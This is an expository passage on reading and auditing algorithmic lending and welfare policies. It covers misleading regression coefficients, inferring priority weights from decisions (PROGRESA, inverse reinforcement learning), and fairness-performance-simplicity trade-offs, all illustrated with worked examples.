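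**Correlated attributes.** A coefficient can have the opposite sign to the attribute's own relationship with the outcome. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of language models, gives the formula for a linear regression with two attributes, each rescaled to the same spread. The coefficient of the attribute with the weaker link to the outcome is

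(*r*_weak − *r*_strong × *r*_between) / (1 − *r*_between²),

where *r*_weak and *r*_strong are the two attributes' correlations with the outcome, and *r*_between is their correlation with each other. Suppose years at the same address has a correlation of 0.2 with repayment, length of credit history has one of 0.5, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The coefficient for years at the same address is then (0.2 − 0.3)/0.64 = −0.16. People who have stayed longer at one address repay more often, but the policy takes points off for it. Among people with equally long credit histories, those who have moved less are slightly worse risks.

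The usual check for correlated attributes, the variance inflation factor, doesn't catch this because it depends only on how the attributes correlate with each other, not on how they relate to the outcome. It is about 1.6 in this example, while analysts often start to worry at 5 or 10. The language-model study reports a value of 1.10 for the pair of predictors it examined.

**Proxies.** A proxy is an attribute that stands in for something the policy doesn't measure. Suppose a bank sends customers in financial trouble to a debt adviser. 50% of them would repay a new loan without advice, and 60% do with it. Among customers who aren't in trouble, and so don't see the adviser, 90% repay. If the only attribute in the data is whether someone saw the adviser, the odds of repayment are 1.5 for those who did and 9 for those who didn't. The coefficient for seeing the adviser is therefore ln(1.5/9),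 or about −1.8. Advice looks harmful, even though it helps people repay, because seeing the adviser stands in for financial trouble.

The outcome can also be a proxy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an American healthcare algorithm that was supposed to find patients with high needs but used their healthcare costs as a measure of need. As a result, it favoured white patients over Black patients. In a model like this, living far from a clinic might have a negative coefficient because people who live far away get less treatment. A reader could easily take the coefficient to mean that they are healthier.

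A **suppressor variable** is an attribute that is unrelated to the outcome but helps a policy by correcting another attribute. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. One attribute is the useful signal plus a disturbance, and a second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the weights are 1 and −1, even though the second attribute carries no information about the signal.

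In lending, the useful signal might be a customer's savings. Suppose two applicants each have savings of €500. One received a salary of €2,400 yesterday and has €2,900 in the account, while the other has already spent this month's salary and has €500. A policy that subtracts recent salary from the balance treats them equally. Its negative coefficient on recent salary prevents people who apply just after payday from gaining an advantage, even though it seems to penalise people for being paid.

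Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example with a simplified formula in which a patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Two patients both have a reading of 125. The first ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, which is enough to explain the reading. The second ate none, so diabetes is almost certain. For data generated this way, the correct logistic regression has a coefficient of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrate. Someone who read the negative coefficient as the effect of carbohydrate would wrongly conclude that eating more of it at breakfast protects against diabetes.

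Suppressors matter most when they are legally protected attributes, such as sex. Men and women may have different normal levels of a substance in the blood. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that a model can subtract the normal level for each sex and so diagnose disease more accurately. The weight on such an attribute can be positive or negative, and can even be larger than the weight on the attribute it corrects. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues apply this to hiring, where a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model uses it to predict performance, or that the model is removing its influence from other attributes. Neither a regulator nor a rejected candidate can tell which from the weight alone.

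Haufe and colleagues conclude that even simple models can't be read unambiguously without knowing how their training data came about. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to readable models that add up one curve per attribute. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for discrimination in a table of coefficients. It matters less for Rudin's argument that the stated reasons should be the ones that produced the decision, because the coefficients still show exactly how the policy reached a score. The applicant with €2,900 can check the bank's subtraction but still needs an explanation of why it subtracts anything.

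A bank can find many coefficients with misleading signs by comparing each attribute separately with the outcome. Recent salary would show no link to repayment, which would make its large negative coefficient look odd. Haufe and colleagues favour methods based on this idea, and Clark and colleagues adapt it to additive models. Martin and Haufe object that it misses attributes that matter only in combination. For example, a loan may be safer when it is in the same currency as the borrower's salary, even if neither currency predicts repayment by itself. The comparison would also have failed for the debt adviser, because customers who saw the adviser really did repay less often, and the bank had to know why they went to interpret that link correctly.

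### What to publish beside a weight

A bank that publishes its priority weights should give readers enough information to work out which choices the weights lead to. If it also publishes coefficients, readers need to know what the policy predicts and how the attributes are related. The bank in the examples is fictional.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| The formula | Utility is 0.3 × approval rate + 0.8 × fairness, both measured from 0 to 1. |
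| The definition of each property | Fairness is one minus the difference in approval rate between north and south, measured on 2,000 applications. |
| Relevant properties left out | We did not count losses from default. |
| The policies available | We compared A, B and C. Approval rate changed the utility by up to 0.042 and fairness by up to 0.136. |
| The exchange rate and its margin | We would give up 2.7 points of approval for a point of fairness. We would choose C at any rate above 1.4. |
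| Who set the weights, and any disagreement | Our risk manager answered 20 questions. A second manager preferred B. We asked no applicants. |
| For each coefficient, the unit and the cut-off | The coefficient is −0.69 per missed payment in the past year. We approve applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is above one third. |
| What the policy predicts, and from which records | It predicts repayment within three years, based on people to whom we lent money. |
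| Each attribute's own link to the outcome | Recent salary has no link to repayment. We subtract it to correct the account balance. |
| Attributes that differ between the groups | Credit histories are shorter in the south, which accounts for part of the approval gap. |

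## Inferring priorities from decisions when no weights are published

Many banks and public agencies publish no priority weights. An outsider who knows who applied and whom the policy selected can still look for priorities that would explain the decisions. Comparing how often the policy selects each group can mislead, because it may select a group more often either because its members gain more from being selected or because it gives their welfare more weight.

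### Separating gains from favouritism

In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a way to separate these two explanations and applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time). Within poor communities, PROGRESA ranked households by a score based on attributes such as income, household structure, indigenous language and housing.

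The researchers first estimated how much each household would gain. They could do this because the government had chosen at random which villages would join first. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and 186 in 2000. Comparing similar households in the two groups showed that the payments raised consumption by about 16% on average, and by more in indigenous households. Young children had slightly fewer sick days, and older children's school attendance hardly changed.

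The next step was to write down the value of paying a household:

value = welfare weight × (*a* + *b*₁ × gain₁ + *b*₂ × gain₂ + *b*₃ × gain₃).

The welfare weight depends on attributes such as income and household size. Each *b* is the value of one kind of gain, and *a* is the value of making the payment regardless of its effects.

Every pair of households in the ranking then gives an inequality. Suppose that only one kind of gain matters, *a* is zero, and a programme ranks three households in this order:

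1. A valley household that would gain 30.
2. A hill household that would gain 20.
3. Another valley household, which would gain 24.

The first comparison means 30 × the valley weight exceeds 20 × the hill weight, so the valley weight is more than 0.67 of the hill weight. The second means it is less than 0.83 of the hill weight. If most valley households would gain 30, most of them will rank above hill households, even though the ranking gives valley welfare less weight.

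In a ranking of thousands of households, some inequalities will contradict each other. Björkegren and colleagues therefore used ordinal logistic regression, which treats the ranking as a series of partly random choices. The first choice is among all households, the second among all those that remain, and so on. The probability of choosing household *i* next is

P(*i*) = e^(value of *i*) / (sum of e^(value) over all remaining households).

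When only two households remain, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that PASTEL uses. The computer searches for the welfare weights and values of *b* that make the actual ranking most probable.

The method needs one more assumption, because welfare weights alone could otherwise explain any ranking. The researchers assumed that some attributes, including the number of women aged 20 to 34, affect how much a household gains but not how much its welfare counts. Comparing households that differ only in these attributes shows how the ranking responds to gains.

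### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

The table converts the study's logarithmic estimates into multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that a household with the attribute counts twice as much as an otherwise similar household without it.

| Attribute | Priority in the ranking | Welfare weight, allowing for gains |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| One more person in the household | 1.12 | 1.11 |
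| Head of household finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Indigenous households had a clear advantage in the ranking, but their larger gains more than accounted for it. Their estimated welfare weight was 16% lower than that of similar non-indigenous households, so they would have ranked even higher if every household had had the same weight. For poorer, larger and less educated households, most of the advantage remained after the researchers allowed for differences in gains.

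*The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the indigenous advantage as about 60%. That figure is the logarithm, 0.606, read as a percentage, and it understates the 83% advantage in the table.

The lower welfare weight for indigenous households is less certain than the importance of gains. The estimated weight was slightly higher for indigenous households than for others when the researchers valued each extra peso of consumption equally, instead of using logarithms, and also when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. When they left out consumption, the estimates were close to those from the ranking alone. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), an earlier version of the study, estimated a weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households. The safest conclusion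 is that the ranking greatly overstates any favouritism towards indigenous households.

These weights show what someone would have to value to justify the ranking, given the gains the researchers measured. They don't reveal anyone's motives. Officials designed the score to identify poor households, not to predict who would gain most. The weights also depend on which attributes the analyst includes. If a policy is racially biased and the analyst leaves out race, the bias may look like a preference about income.

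An audit like this can still show whether a policy matches what the public wants. In 2023, Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents, whose median answer gave indigenous households about 7% more weight than others. VoxDev suggests that civil society groups could run such audits without policymakers' permission. But they would need good data, and few programmes start in randomly chosen villages.

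For a bank, an auditor could replace the applicants' gains with the profit the bank expects from each loan. Björkegren and colleagues suggest a similar change for employers, who want the best workers rather than the people who would benefit most from a job. If southern applicants were more profitable than others and the bank approved them only slightly more often, it might still be holding them to a higher standard.

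### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists have long worked on the same problem and that both fields arrived at the same logistic formula for choices. Economists' models explain the formula's randomness by assuming that people choose what is best for them but know things the observer doesn't, as a caseworker might after meeting an applicant. Inverse reinforcement learning instead builds the randomness into the policy itself.

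The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers there used data from 110 million trips to infer what travellers want, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. This is good evidence that the method can produce useful recommendations, but an auditor also needs evidence that the inferred priorities are the decision-maker's real ones.

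Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to fairness. Their algorithm, FairIRL, receives a set of past decisions by an "expert", along with the true outcomes, and looks for weights on accuracy and several measures of fairness:

1. Measure the expert's accuracy, approval gap and other properties.
2. Create a random policy and measure it in the same way.
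3. Find the weights that best separate the expert from all the policies tried so far.
4. Train a policy that does as well as possible under those weights, and measure it.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the new policies are about as good as the expert, then keep the weights that came closest.

FairIRL has to allow for what the expert could not have known. When a bank decides on a loan, it doesn't know whether the applicant will repay, but the records include the outcome. If FairIRL's own policies could use those outcomes, it would interpret the bank's honest mistakes as deliberate. Blandin and Kash therefore require each new policy to treat applicants with the same attributes alike, regardless of whether they later repaid.

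The FairIRL experiments used two sets of income data and one of Boston house prices, with race as the protected attribute. The experts were four existing fairness algorithms. The tests on the first income dataset included 25 trials for each expert, using random samples of 25,000 records. FairIRL gave a prominent weight to equal approval rates when the expert had equalised them, and to equal opportunity when the expert had aimed for that. For an expert that limited the prediction errors in each group, the weights showed no distinct pattern.

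The learned weights also worked on new data. Blandin and Kash learned weights from decisions about people in Massachusetts and used them to train policies for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. On most measures, these policies came closer to experts trained in Mississippi than policies that copied the Massachusetts decisions did.

The paper suggests learning from a university admissions board, but the experiments included no human decision-makers. A real board may have several aims and apply them inconsistently. The accuracy of the inferred weights is also hard to tell, because the experts were designed to meet fairness conditions and had no true weights for comparison. Some of the measures also overlap, since FairIRL uses both the share of each group that a policy approves and the share it declines, which always add up to 1. Raising both weights by the same amount changes no decision,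 so past decisions can't reveal either weight separately.

### Different weights, the same decisions

Blandin and Kash acknowledge the more general problem of non-identifiability: several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the weighted sum of its own profit and the applicant's gain is positive. The table compares two possible banks, with amounts in euros. Both banks give profit a weight of 1, but one gives the applicant's gain a weight of 1 and the other gives it a weight of 3.

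| Applicant | Expected profit | Expected gain to applicant | Sum with weights 1 and 1 | Sum with weights 1 and 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 100 | 140 | 340 | Approve |
| Ben | −20 | 60 | 40 | 160 | Approve |
| Cleo | −50 | 10 | −40 | −20 | Decline |
| Dario | 30 | −5 | 25 | 15 | Approve |

The two banks make identical decisions, although the second gives three times as much weight to applicants' gains. With a weight of 1 on profit, any weight between 1/3 and 5 on gains would produce the same decisions. If a fifth applicant had an expected profit of −40 and a gain of 20, the first bank would decline and the second would approve. More decisions can therefore narrow the range of possible weights, especially if they include close cases.

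This inference assumes that the bank pursues its aims competently. Suppose a southern applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, and the bank gains 1 if they repay and loses 0.5 if they default. The loan is worth 0.25 to the bank on average, but the bank declines it. An analyst who assumes that the bank knows the true chance will conclude that it puts a penalty of at least 0.25 on lending to this person. But the bank may believe that the chance is 30%, which would make the loan worth −0.05. The auditor can't tell from the decision alone whether the bank needs better forecasts or whether it dislikes lending to southerners and a regulator should step in. The auditor should therefore ask for the bank's forecasts as well.

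In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a decision-maker's priorities can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. The same policy could come from a bank that wants profit and pursues it well, or from one that wants losses and always does the opposite of what would produce them. Watching the bank in more situations doesn't help if the analyst knows nothing about how rational it is. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because some simple explanations are badly wrong. The analyst has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which can't come from observation alone.

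Most methods assume that people choose roughly what is best for them, with some random error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real behaviour never fits such a model exactly. People often avoid risk, for example, while most of the models assume they are neutral towards it. The paper works out which departures from the standard models still allow sound conclusions about the reward, and cites experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors.

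Decision-makers may also still be learning. A bank new to a market may decline good applicants through inexperience, so its early decisions would be a poor guide to its priorities. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches a learner improve over time. They prove that some methods can recover the learner's preferences under certain assumptions about how it learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

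Another option is to ask people to compare possible decisions, much as PASTEL asks them to compare policies. In *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025) infer a fairness objective from such comparisons and demonstrate the method on a COVID-19 scenario about allocating hospital resources. Inferring priorities this way still requires assumptions about how people choose.

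Someone who only wants to improve on past decisions may not need the weights. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) trains a policy to beat earlier decisions as often as possible on accuracy and several fairness measures at once. The approach assumes that the earlier decisions reflect roughly the right priorities, so it doesn't suit an auditor who doubts those priorities.

### Checking a policy with a few questions

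An auditor who knows what the priorities should be has an easier task, because the auditor doesn't need to find the bank's exact weights. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest test that shows whether a system's behaviour is the best possible by the tester's standards.

Suppose an auditor would give up four percentage points of approval for one point of fairness, and so wants the bank to choose C from the three loan policies in the first section. The auditor only needs to ask whether the bank prefers C to B. A bank that does must be willing to give up more than 1.4 points of approval for a point of fairness, and any such bank also prefers C to A. The answer therefore shows whether the bank would choose C, provided that the bank answers truthfully and cares only about a weighted sum of approval and fairness.

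The answer might not hold for other policies. The lender in the previous section, which would give up 2.7 points, would pass the test, but if policy E became available, the lender would switch to it while the auditor would stay with C.

Brown and colleagues prove that short tests can establish exact alignment under similar conditions. The system must always choose what is best according to its own reward, and that reward must be a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses. The tester must also be able to ask about the reward itself or about preferences between courses of action. Seeing only individual actions is not enough, because a system that gives the right answer once might act differently the next time. An auditor who sends a bank made-up applications sees only individual actions, so the bank's answers can expose a fault but can't prove that there are none.

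In one result, two test environments are enough to check a system across infinitely many others, provided the tester can design both freely and see everything the system would do in each. A bank's auditor doesn't have that freedom, because they can invent applicants but can't change the economy in which those applicants would repay their loans.

Brown and colleagues also tried an approximate version in a driving simulator, where they first had to learn the tester's values from comparisons between pairs of drives. With a simulated tester, one six-question test correctly classified every set of reward weights they tried as aligned or misaligned. In a small pilot study where real people made the comparisons, the resulting test was right 72% of the time.

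## Measuring how simplicity, fairness and performance pull against each other

What a bank would have to give up for a fairer policy depends on which other policies it could use, so an auditor can't work this out just from knowing how much the bank values fairness. The bank can find out by training policies with different weights on fairness and comparing the results.

### Drawing the curve

The bank trains each policy to make

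(1 − λ) × performance + λ × fairness

as large as possible, where λ is the priority weight on fairness and lies between 0 and 1. The technical term for combining several goals into one number is scalarisation. At λ = 0.4, the bank would give up to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, points of performance for a point of fairness.

The table gives invented results for trees with 16 leaves. Profit is a percentage of the highest profit. The bank measures profit and fairness on applications it kept out of training.

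| λ | Profit | Fairness | Points of profit lost per point of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.82 | |
| 0.2 | 99 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 0.93 | discard |
| 0.6 | 92 | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 85 | 0.99 | 3.5 |

The tree trained at 0.4 dominates the one trained at 0.5, so the bank discards the latter. This would not happen if training always found the best tree and new applicants were just like the old ones. The last column compares each remaining tree with the one before it. The first six points of fairness reduce profit by one point, while the last two reduce it by seven. A regulator could therefore require a fairness of 0.88 with very little effect on profit, but requiring 0.99 would reduce it a lot.

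To include simplicity in the comparison, the bank draws a separate curve for each size of tree and one for an opaque model. Suppose that at a fairness of 0.94, the opaque model earns 97, the 16-leaf tree 96 and a four-leaf tree 90. Cutting the tree from 16 leaves to four then lowers profit by six points, twice as much as raising fairness from 0.88 to 0.94 does.

### Turning a fairness limit into a weight

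Laws and company rules often set a limit, such as an approval gap of at most six points, instead of a weight. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) show in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* that many such limits lead to the same policies as a weight would.

The bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 0.5 on a default, so with no limit on the gap it approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above one third. Suppose the most profitable way to meet the limit is to lower the cut-off to 0.30 in the south and raise it to 0.367 in the north. On average, the bank then loses 0.05 on a loan at the southern cut-off and earns 0.05 on one at the northern cut-off, as if each southern approval came with a bonus of 0.05 and each northern approval with a charge of 0.05. If the districts have equal numbers of applicants and the bank measures profit per applicant, a weight λ of about 0.024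 gives the same cut-offs. To find the λ that matches a given limit, the bank raises λ until the gap just meets the limit.

A limit and its matching weight stop being equivalent when the applicants change. If next year's southern applicants have lower chances of repaying, a fixed limit forces the cut-offs further apart and costs the bank more. With a fixed weight, the price per point stays the same and the gap grows.

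The equivalence also requires a curve without dents. When the bank had a generous, a middle and a cautious policy, no weights could select the middle one, but the rule "approve as many people as possible with a fairness of at least 0.5" selected it. Rolf and colleagues avoid dents by allowing partly random policies.

Their method covers any benefit that the bank can estimate for each person and add up. The best policy approves an applicant if

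(1 − λ) × expected profit + λ × expected benefit ≥ 0.

Of the four applicants in the previous section, a bank with λ = 0 approves Ana and Dario. It also approves Ben once λ reaches 0.25, which costs the bank €20 and gives Ben €60. At 0.83 it approves Cleo too, which costs the bank €50 and gives Cleo €10. Rolf and colleagues prove that, in general, the more profit the bank has already given up, the less applicants benefit from the next euro it gives up.

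In practice the estimates contain errors, and benefits are usually harder to estimate than profits. The resulting loss on the weighted objective is at most (1 − λ) times the average error in profit plus λ times the average error in benefit. If these errors are €10 and €40, the loss can reach €16 at λ = 0.2 and €25 at λ = 0.5. A bank that gives applicants' benefits a large weight therefore needs to estimate them accurately.

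### Does simplicity create inequity?

People often expect simple policies to be fairer because bias is easier to spot in them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplification itself harms the disadvantaged group. The argument has five premises:

1. Each person has a true value to the decision maker, such as a chance of repaying. It depends on the person's attributes, and people with the same attributes have the same value whatever their group.
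2. One group is at a disadvantage all the way up the scale. The higher the value, the smaller that group's share of the people who have it.
3. Different sets of people don't have exactly equal average values by coincidence.
4. A simple policy sorts people into cells by some attributes and ignores the others, as a short tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's true average as their score, and at least one cell mixes people with different values.
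5. The decision maker approves people from the highest score down until it reaches a quota. It would like the approved people to have high values (efficiency) and to include many from the disadvantaged group (equity).

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two results from these premises. First, for every simple policy, another policy is at least as efficient and equitable at every quota, and better on both counts at some quota. Second, adding group membership to a simplified policy that ignores it makes the policy more efficient but less equitable.

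A small example shows how this works. Suppose 90% of people with attribute *x* repay their loans and 50% of people without it do, in the north and the south alike. In the north 80% of people have *x*, and in the south 20% do. A bank that knows whether someone has *x* learns nothing more from their district. If it drops *x* from the policy, the district predicts repayment:

- north: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%
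- south: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

Now suppose 1,000 people apply from each district and the bank can make 1,000 loans.

| Policy | Loans repaid | Loans to the south |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone with *x* | 900 | 200 |
| Ignore *x* and choose at random | 700 | 500 |
| Ignore *x* and choose by district | 820 | 0 |
| Approve southerners with *x*, then choose at random | 722 | 556 |

Once the bank ignores *x*, it can gain 120 repaid loans by excluding everyone in the south. Those excluded include 200 southerners who have *x* and are as reliable as any northerner who has it. The last policy beats random choice on both measures, as the first result predicts.

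This may have happened in hiring. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial disparities in callbacks increased after some places barred employers from asking about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

In a very short policy, group membership can be more useful than any single attribute that determines success. Suppose people succeed if they have at least two of three attributes, and each attribute is present in 90% of one group and 10% of the other. If the groups are equally large and the decision maker can approve half of all applicants, choosing by group gives a success rate of 97% among those approved, compared with 91% when choosing by any single attribute.

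### How far the argument reaches

The policy in the last row of the table has to use the applicant's district, because it puts southerners with *x* ahead of northerners with *x*. If the law forbids this, the bank can only vary how many people with *x* it approves. Each one it approves in place of someone without *x* adds 0.4 repaid loans and takes away 0.6 southern approvals. In this example, a bank that can't use the district therefore has to trade repaid loans against southern approvals, and the simple policy is a reasonable choice for someone who cares most about access. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend including group membership partly because lawmakers need to know what is lost by banning its use.

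The result also depends on how one measures equity. The last policy approves 56% of southerners and 44% of northerners, an approval gap of 11 points, while random choice has none. But the simple policy does worse on this measure too, because a bank that used both *x* and the district could approve 500 people from each district, starting with those who have *x*, and 780 of them would repay.

Premise 2 requires more than a lower average for the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where that group has a slightly lower average value, 0.174 against 0.182, but more of the very best applicants. After the policy drops one attribute, knowing who belongs to which group helps the disadvantaged group, because its members with the remaining attribute average 0.825, while the others with that attribute average 0.72. An auditor who wants to rely on the theorem therefore has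 to compare the groups at every level.

Premise 1 will rarely hold exactly for a bank, because its data never include everything that affects repayment. The district may therefore help predict repayment even in the bank's most detailed model, and simplifying that model could increase the existing temptation to use the district.

The theorems don't cover every readable form of policy. They apply to short trees and other rules that sort people into cells, but whether they extend to linear scores is an open question. Chen and colleagues' home-equity model uses all 23 attributes and is still readable. The better policy may also be short. The one in the table needs a single test, "from the south and has *x*", and one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own examples goes from two cells to three. The argument is a good reason to include attributes that matter, but a much weaker reason to prefer a neural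 network.

### Regulating a complex model through its explanation

A regulator who can't read a complex policy may struggle to make a bank use it, even if it is the better policy. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) tested a way around this problem on about 300,000 American credit files. The lender's score used 518 attributes and a large collection of decision trees to predict whether people would repay a credit card, and the lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The score did not use race or ethnicity, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses to measure the gap between minority and other applicants.

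The regulator can either allow only simple models, in this case a linear regression on five attributes, or allow complex scores but restrict their simple explanations. Under the second option, the regulator summarises the score with a linear regression on five attributes and requires the coefficients to have certain values. In one version, this reduced the coefficient on the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue from 0.256 to 0.143, so a rise of ten percentage points in that share raised the predicted risk of default by about 1.4 points instead of 2.6.

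An "agnostic" explanation uses the five attributes that best summarise repayment. A "targeted" one uses the five that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority. Prediction error is the Brier score used earlier, where lower is better.

| Policy | Approval gap, in points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restrictions | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
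| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, agnostic explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The detailed results in Blattner and colleagues' paper show that the regulator's simple model cut the gap by 3.5 percentage points, from 4.5 to 1.0, although their introduction says it cut the gap by only 1.0 point. The stronger argument against the model is its prediction error, which was 22% higher than the unrestricted score's. The targeted explanation raised the error by only 10% and closed the gap.

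These results fit Kleinberg and Mullainathan's argument. Simple models had smaller gaps than the unrestricted complex model, but both restricted complex models dominated them without using group membership as an input.

A linear regression on five of 518 attributes is a very weak readable model, though. Blattner and colleagues report that the findings also hold with ten attributes, but they did not test anything like Chen and colleagues' additive score, which matched opaque models on other credit data. The comparison shows that a handful of attributes is too few, but not what a well-built readable policy would lose.

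Regulating by explanation would still leave applicants with a score that nobody can read. It also requires a capable regulator. In the experiment, the regulator had to train its own complex score on the same data before it could set the coefficients. Blattner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this approach beats simple models only when a few attributes can describe the disagreement between lender and regulator better than they can describe the regulator's ideal score.

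### A fair tree for Swiss job programmes

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, tried to make a policy both readable and fair. They used records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. A policy assigns each person to a programme, such as a computer course or vocational training, and its value is the average number of months people are employed over the next 31 months. A policy is fair if its assignments don't depend on gender or nationality, which together define four groups.

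The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many months each person would work after each programme.
2. Replace each attribute with the person's rank within their own group. Someone who earned more than 40% of Swiss men and someone who earned more than 40% of foreign women both get 0.40, even if their earnings were very different. People with tied values, such as everyone with a degree, get random ranks within the range they share.
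3. Search for the short tree with the highest value, using these ranks for age, past earnings and having a degree.
4. Translate each threshold back into ordinary units, separately for each group. If the tree splits at 0.33 and the nearest people in a group have ranks of 0.32 and 0.35 and values of 1.5 and 3, the threshold for that group is 2.

Step 4 turns one tree of ranks into four readable trees. When many people are exactly at a threshold, the tree randomly sends a fixed share of them each way, so two people with the same attributes can get different programmes.

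Cramér's V measures how closely programme and group are linked, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The last tree in the table also applies the ranking method to the estimated benefits.

| Policy | Readable | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | No | 14.528 | 0.065 |
| Best programme for each person | No | 18.174 | 0.097 |
| The same, with adjusted estimates | No | 18.152 | 0.028 |
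| Computer course for everyone | Yes | 17.873 | 0 |
| Tree with gender and nationality | Yes | 17.909 | 0.459 |
| Tree without them | Yes | 17.882 | 0.266 |
| Fairness-adjusted tree | Yes | 17.882 | 0.077 |

Replacing the best opaque policy with the best tree reduces work by 0.27 months, or about eight days, per person. Replacing that tree with the fair one reduces it by less than a day. Readability therefore lowered performance much more than fairness did, although both reductions were small. Some individual effects were larger than these averages. Compared with the tree that left out gender and nationality, the fair tree made about 5% of people worse off, by one to two months on average, and about 5% better off by a similar amount.

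Bearth and colleagues consider the fair tree the best balance of the three goals. But sending everyone to a computer course is perfectly fair, needs no tree and loses 0.009 months, or about a quarter of a day. On these figures, an agency seems to have little reason to use the tree. The tree might be more useful if places were limited. In reality, only about a quarter of these people joined a programme, but the calculations ignore budgets and capacity. Caseworkers seem to do far worse, but the comparison is unfair to them for the same reason. On Cramér's V, they did slightly better than the fair tree.

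The fair tree isn't completely fair because the method adjusts each attribute separately, and combinations such as age and earnings can still reveal someone's group. Leaving out gender and nationality is not a reliable alternative. It reduced Cramér's V here, but it made the tree less fair when Bearth and colleagues measured employment only in later months.

The readable version also makes the unequal treatment visible. Its first two tests are gender and nationality, so people with the same past earnings can get different programmes. An agency that publishes such a tree would have to explain that the thresholds differ to give the groups equal access, and the law may not allow different thresholds.

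### Whose benefit counts, and whether chance may decide

The shape of the trade-off curve depends on which measures the bank plots. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring how decisions affect everyone involved instead of how accurate the predictions are. In an example with German credit data, they measure the lender's utility as expected profit and fairness by how applicants' utility differs between groups. Policies that gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity were often poor choices on these measures.

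Gupta and colleagues compare two fairness aims. The Rawlsian aim, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the best result for the worse-off group, and the egalitarian aim is equality between the groups. With separate cut-offs for each group, a policy could do well on the Rawlsian measure and keep about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. Removing all egalitarian unfairness left the lender with less than 75%. The utility lost to fairness could therefore be about 2% or more than 25%, depending on which kind of fairness is meant.

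Randomising between policies can also make decisions fairer. Suppose one policy earns 100 and has an approval rate 10 percentage points higher for northerners than for southerners, while another earns 90 and favours southerners by the same margin. Both have a fairness of 0.90. If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose the policy, it earns 95 on average and the gap disappears. In the German example, Gupta and colleagues found that randomised policies strictly dominated fixed cut-offs on the egalitarian measure.

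A published trade-off curve should state whether its policies decide partly by chance, because a bank that won't make loan decisions by chance can't reach some of the points on a randomised curve. Another bank might accept randomisation only for people very close to a cut-off, where its predictions can hardly tell them apart.

### When the trade-off disappears

If applicants in both districts had the same spread of repayment chances, a single cut-off would maximise profit and approve the same share of applicants from each, so the bank would face no trade-off. A bank whose policy is not yet on the frontier can also improve both profit and fairness until it gets there. And when many different policies perform about equally well, as in the Swiss data, fairness can require almost no loss of performance.

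In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) describe a bank that draws its trade-off curve from past applicants, although its loans change the people who apply next. A policy that looks like a good compromise on the old data may turn out worse for both sides than a fairer one.

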